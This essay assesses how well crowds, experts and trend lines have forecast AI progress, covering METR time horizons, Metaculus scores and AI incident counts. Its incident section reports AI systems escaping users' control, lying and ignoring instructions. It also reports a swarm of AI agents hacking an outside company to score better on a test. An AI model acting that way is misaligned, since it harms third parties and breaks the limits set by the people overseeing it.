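The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models during 2025. The median forecast probability of an increase was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The question on persuasion was voided.

The mean Brier score on those three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to show that the crowd was bad at this, but the scores don't show skill either. The weapons question accounts for most of the error. Many respondents argued, correctly, that models wouldn't invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if a model gave real help to someone with basic training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

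Respondents, however, overestimated the rise in public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4 percent to 2 percent, but it reached only 0.625 percent. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2 points, while the crowd was off by 1.4. Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a small round number, which seems likely, since few of them would have had a sense of such small percentages.

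### Does accuracy on benchmarks show whose AGI date to trust?

The AI Futures Project pointed out that the survey's respondents had been about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, so a naive reading would put the world on track to reach it in 2030.

In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about the same on the benchmark questions. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher scores on FrontierMath, but the overall results don't favour either group's date.

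The 2022 tournament had a similar result. The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI risk, and found correlations close to zero. So a good record over one to three years is a reason to trust someone's forecast of next year's scores, but little reason to adopt their view of 2040. The evidence may change in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent probability and experts gave it 9 percent.

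### Metaculus on AI, and the "near chance" dispute

Metaculus has the longest record on AI questions, and most of its published scoring is from 2023. A March 2023 analysis found that the platform did worse on AI questions than on its questions overall. The community forecast had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no AI questions, which critics described as "near chance".

Metaculus replied that the analysis had covered only a small subset, and it scored every resolved question in its AI categories, 64 yes/no and 88 numerical. It scored the numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score, against a baseline that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range.

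| | Yes/no questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community forecast (median of users) | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus was right on the narrow point that critics can't infer from the crowd's score of 0.207 on yes/no questions that it was badly calibrated. Metaculus found that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than that nearly a quarter of the time on the same questions. In its simulations, the odds of matching the baseline by luck on the numerical questions were below one in a thousand.

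But the simulation also shows that 64 questions can establish little, and always answering 50 percent is an easy baseline to beat. If 30 percent of the questions resolved yes, answering 30 percent to all of them would score 0.21, though that requires knowing the base rate, which isn't trivial in a new field. A community score of 0.207 could therefore reflect real insight or just a sensible expectation that most announced breakthroughs don't arrive on time.

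Metaculus also averaged each score over the whole life of the question. The average includes the last weeks, when the answer is often nearly public, so it makes the forecast a reader would have seen a year ahead look more accurate than it was. The MATH question is an extreme case. Its page displays a community forecast of 95 percent next to a result of 94.8, but that is apparently the forecast at closing, months after OpenAI had published its best scores.

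The weighted forecast counts users with good records more heavily and makes the result more extreme. That helped on yes/no questions and hurt on numerical ones, where Metaculus found that the crowd was already overconfident on its worst misses.

Open Philanthropy (2023), a charitable funder, examined a prize tournament it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. The analysis used a log score, on which a forecast that spreads its probability evenly gets zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. About 30 percent of the tournament forecasts scored below zero. The questions may have been harder than usual, or the forecasters less engaged.

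Accuracy on Metaculus didn't fall as the gap between a question's closing and its resolution grew, at least up to about two years. It also had no relation to the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100. A forecast from 30 people may therefore be nearly as accurate as one from 90, but the finding doesn't cover questions with only five forecasters.

These results are dated, because most of the questions came due before or shortly after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and both the pace of AI and the people following it have changed a lot since. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects 11 more recent Metaculus analyses, from October 2024 to May 2026, that compare how well AI systems and people forecast world events. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons. This is useful for deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a forecast, but it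 doesn't measure how accurately people forecast AI.

### Different crowds, and a missing test

Steinhardt's comparison suggests caution in applying one crowd's record to another. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts on MATH and MMLU from Hypermind, another forecasting platform. Its forecasters predicted a MATH score of 12.7 percent for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3 percent. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with those of Metaculus and Hypermind.

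Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind forecast MATH well but was far too low on MMLU, where the result fell well outside its range. Its median MMLU forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing models would give about 74 percent. He ranked the tournament's AI experts below Metaculus and himself, followed by its superforecasters and then Hypermind. He based this ranking on two benchmarks and had to judge the tournament's 2024 forecasts before 2024, but the later tournament results also put experts ahead of superforecasters.

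Crowds who answered nearly the same question within a few weeks of each other gave quite different answers. Traders on real-money exchanges are another crowd. According to Asterisk, sports betting makes up roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's volume, and few of those bettors will have views on FrontierMath. The few who trade AI contracts may or may not know far more than the typical survey respondent, and Metaculus's record can't settle that.

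No published study seems to have directly compared real-money prices on AI questions with a trend model's forecasts of the same questions on the same dates. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed tracking the calibration of researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets on near-term AI questions as future work.

Comparing markets with trend models directly wouldn't be hard. For every resolved contract on a published number, one could record the market midpoint 60 days before the number was checked, fit a trend line using only the data available that day, and score both forecasts. The obstacle is sample size. If the two Brier scores on a single question typically differ by 0.15 in either direction, detecting a true average gap of 0.02 at two standard errors takes (2 × 0.15 / 0.02)², or 225, independent questions. Contracts on the same leaderboard are correlated, so five of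 them count as far fewer than five independent questions.

The Epoch index record for 2026 will provide one test of these forecasts within weeks. In April, the median forecast on Manifold, where traders don't bet real money, was about 174, and the straight-line trend gave 170. Cotra's January forecast was 169, almost exactly the record at the time, 154, plus a year of growth at 15.5 points. The forecasts are too close together for one result to show which method is better.

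### Where the errors fall, by type of question

**Benchmark scores.** Crowds have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, though by less over time. Their forecasts for MATH in 2022 were far too low, and Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus also underestimated benchmarks in its tournament. By 2025 the survey's median was too high on one benchmark, close on two and too low on two. For a benchmark with several years of records, the evidence supports starting from the trend and moving up a little if the crowd is higher. If the crowd is lower, it's worth finding out whether people have a specific reason, such as a test that is nearly saturated, or just think the tasks look hard.

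Some forecasters still seem cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts from its current panel on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expect the record score to reach 60 percent or more by 2030.

**Milestones without a benchmark score.** One-off milestones have no series of past scores to extend, and there are few records of how well people forecast them. In January 2026 Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20 percent. If she was calibrated, about five of the ten should happen. She reviewed the list in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest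 problem at that year's mathematical olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It could probably write a passable visual novel, and she thought it had met the spirit of one of the harder tasks, producing publishable mathematics. That makes about four, with more than four months left. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. She was grading her own forecasts, but benchmark forecasts have erred in the same direction.

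Metaculus forecasts of paper counts and computing power were too high. Open Philanthropy warns that the hardware questions were partly about supercomputers that do little AI work, and that the number of new papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. A forecaster could have checked both before extending any trend. When the forecasts were too high, they tended to be far too high, with the true value below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

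The evidence on financial forecasts conflicts. Metaculus forecasts of economic indicators such as technology companies' market values were slightly too high, though not by a statistically significant amount, while respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated AI revenue by nearly half. Market value and revenue are different measures, and both samples are small. For revenue, a range with a long upper tail seems safest.

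**Announcements, deals and politics.** The survey did no better than chance on OpenAI's ratings. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has a longer record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. If partial successes count as half, the report's predictions from 2018 to 2024 were right 75 percent of the time on industry matters such as products and adoption, 63 percent on research, and 38 percent each on investment and geopolitics. These percentages are a poor measure of forecasting skill because the writers grade themselves, give no probabilities and deliberately choose unlikely events. The differences between topics are more informative, although investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each.

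The State of AI Report attributes most of its missed predictions to timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until 2022. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model in the next year was also too early. Trend lines can't help much with predicting a merger or an export ban, so for these questions a forecast of whether something will happen deserves more trust than a forecast of when.

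## A worked case: the length of software task AI could finish in 2026

At the start of 2026, the best AI model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 5 hours. Forecasts of how much this task length would grow by December 31 came from traders, METR staff, an expert panel and several trend lines. By late November it had reached roughly a working week, longer than most of the human forecasters expected.

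### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives every model the same set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks the answers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version. METR pays professionals to do the same tasks and times them, typically with about four attempts per task, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

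According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model then gets six tries at each task. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h gives a 50 percent chance, so h is the time horizon. For any other success rate p, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

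horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 2/3, the 80 percent horizon is 12 × (1/4)^1.5, or 1.5 hours, and the model still has a 39 percent chance of finishing a 24-hour task. Because the curve is so flat, small errors in the measured success rate noticeably change the horizon. If the model solved 53 percent of 12-hour tasks instead of 50 percent, its 50 percent horizon would be 14.4 hours.

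A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to each project, so a 2-hour task is roughly one a freelancer could do in 2 hours. Somebody who knew the code might need much less time.

A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated tries at the same task therefore add less information than independent tries would. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's tries at a task agreed 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the tries had been independent.

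### Extending the trend from 5 hours

Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the start of the year, with a horizon that METR first put at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Starting from 5 hours, the trend forecast is:

year-end horizon = 5 × 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Choosing the doubling time is difficult. METR's original estimate was 7 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* used the new data to estimate a doubling time of about 3.5 months, between the 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025 and the 3 months for models from 2025 alone.

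| Doubling time | Models it is fitted to | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (212 days) | 2019 to early 2025 | 16 hours |
| 135 days | 2025, up to August | 33 hours |
| 4 months | 2024 and 2025 | 40 hours |
| 3.5 months | Midway between the rows above and below | 54 hours |
| 3 months | 2025 only | 80 hours |

All five forecasts extend "the METR trend", but the highest is five times the lowest. The starting date adds uncertainty too. Opus 4.5 came out in late November, and counting from then raises the forecast from 16 to 19 hours if task length doubles every 7 months, and from 54 to 69 hours if it doubles every 3.5 months.

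METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a faster-than-exponential curve on AI models from 2019 to March 2025, and both alternatives fitted much worse. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### What people expected

On January 14, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the year-end record, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate because recent progress might have been faster.

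Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* offered a separate contract for each of 18 thresholds. In a copy from February 1, traders gave a 53 percent chance to more than 20 hours and 45 percent to more than 21, so their median was just over 20 hours. They gave 14 percent to more than 40 hours. The market was thin, with about 30 traders and 9,000 points of volume. One user offered to buy 10,000 points of Yes at 59 percent, more than the market's total volume. The 19-hour contract stood at exactly 59 percent, so that one offer may have been holding the price there.

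A commenter reported a poll of METR staff. Twelve people gave an average 68 percent chance that the record would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average 29 percent chance that it would pass 32 hours. Manifold's traders put the same chances at 71 and 23 percent. Interpolating between the staff's two answers puts their median at about 22 hours.

These medians imply doubling times of five to six months, slower than the pace of the previous two years. People seem to have compromised between the 7-month trend and the recent one. The essay on METR's new data also gives a specific argument for a slowdown. Companies had sped up progress by using increasing amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Once that took up a large share of their computing power, they could no longer scale it up so quickly. The essay's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

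The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey asked about the 80 percent horizon instead, when the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. A 7-month doubling time also gives 3.4 hours. In May, just before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The experts' median forecast was then 18 minutes above the record, with nearly eight months left in the year.

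Some of this error came from treating METR's latest figure as the current state of AI. METR takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, often longer, and doesn't evaluate some models at all. A forecaster in late April could have allowed for models that were already in use but had no published time horizon.

### A surprise in February

A second Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, covered models released by February 28, using whatever METR had reported by April 30. Traders put 57 percent on 6 to 8 hours, 25 percent on 4 to 6 hours and 13 percent on 8 to 16 hours. One trader called 6 to 8 hours "the obvious bet". Extrapolating the trend to a model released 2.5 months after Opus 4.5 gives a similar range, from 6.4 hours with a 7-month doubling time to 8.2 hours with a 3.5-month one.

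These prices come from an archived copy dated March 25, but traders almost certainly set them more than a month earlier. On February 20, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. The market was going to settle on the highest figure, so traders would not have left 57 percent on 6 to 8 hours after that estimate. The archive date shows when somebody stored the page, which may already have been out of date. Treating it as the date of the prices would suggest that Manifold's traders ignored a published result for nearly five weeks.

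On March 3, METR lowered the estimate to about 12 hours because it had mistakenly included a penalty term when fitting its curves. The penalty probably made the curves too flat, which puts the 50 percent point at a longer task length for a model that solves most of the tasks.

Both figures fall in the 8-to-16-hour band, so the correction didn't change this market's result. If each band is scored as a yes/no question, the traders' average Brier score is 0.19, worse than the 0.14 from giving each of the six bands an equal chance.

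The correction could have mattered in the year-end market, whose rules let the creator settle a threshold as soon as a model passed it. The creator could have paid out on "more than 14 hours" on February 20, and 11 days later no model would have been above 14 hours. This would probably have done no lasting harm, because later models scored higher, but it is unwise to settle early on an estimate that METR may still revise.

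On March 5, Cotra wrote that her January forecast already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take people more than 8 hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She now guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

That is about what the trend gives from the new starting point. A task length of 12 hours in early February, doubling every 3.5 months, reaches 102 hours by December 31. Even with a 7-month doubling time, it reaches 35 hours. One new measurement roughly doubled the forecast that assumes 3.5-month doubling, even though the measurement was very imprecise. Its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 3.5-month trend gives 45 hours from the bottom of that range and 560 from the top.

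### When the tasks ran out

The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because METR can locate the 50 percent point only with tasks long enough that the model fails about half of them. Opus 4.6 failed few of METR's tasks, the longest of which took people about 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described the expanded task set as nearly saturated. When METR added the Mythos preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

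Twelve of the 18 thresholds in Manifold's year-end market were above 16 hours. METR's staff had anticipated the problem. They assumed in their forecasts that METR would still publish a similar measure, and they gave the question only about a 60 percent chance of resolving clearly.

The meaning of a price depends on how the market's creator would handle a missing number, which the rules didn't cover. If the creator would have cancelled the market and returned the stakes, 53 percent for more than 20 hours was the forecast chance of passing 20 hours if METR kept measuring. If the creator would have used the last reliable figure, every high threshold would have resolved No if METR stopped. With a 40 percent chance of METR stopping, the same price would have implied a 0.53 / 0.6, or 88 percent, chance of passing 20 hours if METR continued. Most traders were probably assuming that the market would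 be cancelled if METR stopped, because their 71 percent for 16 hours is so close to the staff's 68 percent.

### METR's November update

METR published its new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, notes that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

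On tasks that a program can grade, progress continued at the recent pace. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week could mean anything from 35 to 50 hours.

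The staff's worry that the question might never resolve proved unfounded, at least for the year-end market. Its rules refer only to the longest 50 percent horizon that METR measures for any AI system and don't specify a set of tasks, so a November figure should count. At about 40 hours, every threshold up to 36 hours resolves Yes, and the 40-hour threshold depends on METR's exact number.

The February market had stricter wording. It used METR's most comprehensive set of tasks, and its creator warned that he might cancel it if METR published only separate horizons for different groups of tasks. A similar rule on a year-end market could have caused a dispute, because the November update separates work that needs judgment from work that a program can check.

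The comparison with January is also weaker because the 5-hour and 40-hour figures came from different sets of tasks, so some of the eightfold rise could come from that change. A forecaster can check this only by comparing results for models that METR has measured on both sets.

### How much the number can bear

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 models, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

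This doesn't undermine the 2026 forecasts much. The researchers' curves nearly match METR's for the strongest models, and they don't dispute that growth is exponential. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into hours, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more for anyone extending the trend line to 2027. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with length beyond about 30 hours. If it flattens out again, a small gain in ability could raise an AI model's horizon from 40 hours to 400, and a trend model fitted to earlier data would forecast far too short a horizon.

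Cotra has suggested a reason to expect this. People can usually split a month-long software project into smaller pieces, so a very long task may be little more than a set of shorter ones. She thinks this probably won't hold completely, because planning the split is hard. Her argument still seems a better reason for a long upper tail than the ordinary uncertainty in the slope.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats each estimate as exact, although it may rest on a handful of attempts and ignores the people who failed. Allowing for this in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference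 between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a reported horizon of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours.

Errors of this kind mostly cancel out for someone forecasting METR's own number. If the human times are all too short by the same proportion, the January and November records are both too low, but the growth rate between them is unchanged. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out, and one could arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that without more data from METR.

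### The nearest forecast

Taking the November figure as 40 hours:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Compared with 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, 7-month doubling | 16 | 2.5 times too low |
| Manifold's median, February 1 | 20 | 2 times too low |
| METR staff poll, interpolated median | 22 | 1.8 times too low |
| Cotra's median, January | 24 | 1.7 times too low |
| Trend, 4-month doubling | 40 | About right |
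| Trend, 3.5-month doubling | 54 | 1.3 times too high |
| Cotra's guess, March | Over 100 | At least 2.5 times too high |

The 4-month trend was nearest, mainly because it extended the pace of 2024 and 2025, which continued. The human forecasters allowed for a slowdown that hadn't happened by November. Their ranges were more sensible than their medians, since 40 hours is right at Cotra's 80th percentile and Manifold's traders gave an 18 percent chance to anything above 36 hours.

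Some of the trend's accuracy was luck, though. When GPT-6 Astra launched in early September, the 4-month trend, counted from the release of Opus 4.5, had reached only 25 hours. Models were ahead of the trend, and the forecast looks right because METR's latest figure is for a model that was already months old by December. If METR measures a newer model before December 31, the record could be much higher. Starting from 40 hours in early September, a 3.6-month doubling time gives 85 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's March guess would then be closer than the 4-month trend.

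Even if the record stays at 40 hours, the result is only mild evidence for trends over crowds. Manifold's traders put about 9 percent on a record between 36 and 45 hours. A trend forecaster with a median of 40 hours and a typical error of a factor of 1.65 would have put about 18 percent there. The outcome is twice as likely under the trend forecast, so someone who started undecided should now be about 67 percent confident in the trend. That overstates the case for trends, because it assumes the forecaster would have picked a doubling time of 4 months in January, when 3 months and 7 months both had supporters.

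The crowd forecasts aren't independent evidence either, because the forecasters were looking at the same chart and some had probably read each other's work. Crowd forecasts also aren't always lower than trend forecasts. On the Epoch index, Manifold's traders forecast a higher value than the straight-line trend.

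## Forecasting AI incidents

Forecasters of AI incidents have no standard measure like METR's time horizon, which comes from running every model through the same tasks. An incident enters the records only if somebody notices it, reports it and decides that it counts, so a change in any of those steps can change the count while the danger stays the same. The worst incidents are also so rare that a trend model may have no past cases to work with.

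### What the records count

The AI Incident Database collects media reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one numbered entry. Stanford University's AI Index publishes yearly totals, which stayed below 100 until 2022, according to Globaia. The total was 149 in 2023, and RockCyber gives 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

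The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect reports from the news instead of relying on submissions. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor includes both incidents, which cause harm, and hazards, which could cause harm, a distinction from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). Its total rose from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 to about 18,935 around November 10, or roughly 700 entries a month.

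Two other counts cover a narrower range of incidents but draw on more than news reports. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government funds, searches transcripts that users post online for cases of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many came from internal tests, and most had caused no known harm.

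| Record | What it counts | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm and near-harm in media reports | About 44 entries a month, February to September 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Harm and potential harm that software finds in the news | About 700 a month, September to November 2026 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Misbehaviour in transcripts that users post | Over 300 in July 2026 |
| Companies' investigations | Problematic steps in testing and real use | Tens of thousands in "recent months" |

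The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the observatory's July figure was almost double June's. The increase could have come from more misbehavior by models, more people using them, or more users posting transcripts. The OECD's software then logged the news coverage of the tally as a separate entry, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

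Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare media reports with a more complete record, because California makes companies report every collision during testing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database had at most 4 driverless-car incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months didn't raise it much. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles seemed to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount. The database was therefore almost no help in judging whether the cars were getting safer.

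### Building a count model

The simplest question is how many incidents the database will list for a given year. The annual total rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, which is growth by a factor of 1.56 a year. Another year at that rate would give 564 for 2026.

The usual model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently at a known rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is √564, or about 24. This is far too small, because incidents come in clusters and nobody knows the rate exactly.

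Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes a cluster of entries from Kosovo. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search local news there and work backwards, and at least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July came from Kosovo. Editors had added 109 entries in the previous three months and 108 in the three before that. Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters like this one as a measure of how often harm occurred.

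The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra variation:

variance = mean + α × mean²

Setting α to zero gives the Poisson model. Abraham and colleagues used an α of 1.5 for monthly deepfake incidents. At the average of 2.9 a month, that raises the standard deviation from 1.7 to 3.9. If months vary independently, α for a full year is a twelfth as large, which means a typical error of about 35 percent. Errors in different categories should partly cancel in the database's overall total, so suppose that its typical error is 20 percent, or an α of 0.04:

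| Entries for 2026 | Poisson | Negative binomial, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 99.7% | 70% |
| 600 or more | 7% | 36% |
| 700 or more | Practically zero | 12% |

Both columns could still be badly wrong if the question counts something slightly different. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that past years' totals keep changing, which suggests that incidents are counted by the date they happened. Among the first 119 dated entries in Atherton's list for May to July, 47 happened before 2026, 37 of them in 2025.

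By September 21 the AI Incident Database had reached entry 1697, so editors had added 336 entries since the end of January, a pace of about 526 a year. If only 60 percent of the year's entries are for incidents that happened in 2026, the total for 2026 will be about 320 at the end of December, well short of 564. Late additions will raise it, as they did for 2025, and the May-to-July list may have held more old cases than usual. But the answer to a question on "AI incidents in 2026" would be around 320 if it counts by event date and above 500 if it counts by entry date.

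The last step goes from the total to the chance of a severe case. If N is the expected number of incidents and q is the share that are severe:

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−N × q)

With 564 incidents, the chance of at least one severe incident is 43 percent if one in 1,000 is severe, and 5.5 percent if one in 10,000 is. Nobody knows the severe share well enough to choose between those rates. When two expert reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement score was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The severe share may also be shrinking. If most of the growth in incidents comes from reporters noticing more fake celebrity adverts, the chance of a disaster hasn't grown by the same factor of 1.56.

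### Published forecasts of incident counts

Few researchers have forecast incident counts, and their results vary widely. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used the OECD monitor's counts from January 2018 to October 2024, which passed 500 a month in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. Incidents exceed 2,500 a month by 2030 in its worst case, while strong regulation makes them decline after 2025 in its best case.

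Steady growth from 500 to 2,500 incidents a month over seven years would have brought the count to about 1,000 by autumn 2026. The actual count is about 700, which is below the 2024 peak, so incidents aren't on track for the worst case, assuming the OECD's software still counts them the same way. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Abraham and colleagues applied three models to deepfake incidents and got estimates ranging from 2.6 to 16.4 a month. They concluded that models alone can't determine how a risk is developing, and proposed that expert panels use them as one input. That conclusion seems right, since the models differ mainly in how they treat reporting and exposure, neither of which can be determined from the incident data.

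Correcting the counts for errors doesn't avoid the problem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) fits a negative binomial model to security incidents that software has sorted into 20 categories. If the software finds 100 incidents, 80 of them genuine, and catches half of all genuine cases, the true number is about 160. For 16 of the categories, however, the researchers had not directly measured what share of genuine cases the software caught in one of their sources, so they assumed roughly 1 percent, with a range of about 0.05 to 3 percent. The correction could therefore multiply the count by anything from 34 to nearly 2,000.

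### Events that have never happened

A count model has nothing to extrapolate when the count is zero. There are two standard estimates for such cases. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary year in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. If an event hasn't happened in four years, the chance for next year is:

(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1 in 6

The Jeffreys rule adds half a year with an event and half a year without one to the four quiet years, which gives 0.5 / 5, or a 1 in 10 chance of an event in the next year. Over the next five years, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of at least one event and the Jeffreys rule gives 32 percent. The data don't favour either rule, and the estimates differ this much because four quiet years are little evidence.

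Both rules treat every year as equally risky. That is a poor assumption for AI, because far more people used it in 2025 than in 2022, and the models were much more capable. One fix is to measure the past in units of next year's risk. If risk doubles every year, the last four years were worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 0.94, of next year. With E as that sum:

chance next year = 1 − (E / (E + 1))^a

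Here a is 1 for Laplace's rule and 0.5 for the Jeffreys rule.

| Yearly growth in risk | E | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20% | 11% |
| 1.56 times, as in the database's totals | 1.49 | 40% | 23% |
| Doubling | 0.94 | 52% | 30% |

The values in the first row are slightly above 1 in 6 and 1 in 10 because this version lets the event happen at any time, not just once a year.

The rules also ignore how extreme the event is. If AI has never caused a billion-dollar accident or a trillion-dollar one, both rules give the two events the same probability, which can't be right. *The curve of AI death* suggests starting from a power law, under which very large disasters are much rarer than medium ones but account for much of the damage, as with plagues and financial crises. This puts the probabilities in the right order, but the steepness of the curve for AI is a guess.

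People may disagree about whether a loss-of-control incident has already happened. In mid-2026, a swarm of hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to do better on a cybersecurity test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed this and similar cases at Level 2 on its scale of loss of control. Anyone asking for the chance of a "first" loss-of-control incident would have to say which level counts.

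Skilled forecasters also disagree about unprecedented AI incidents. In October 2024, six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 10, 1, 40, 16, 2 and 35 percent for an AI catastrophe of a kind nobody had seen. The group published 9.7 percent, but the simple average of the six forecasts is 17 percent.

### What people have bet on

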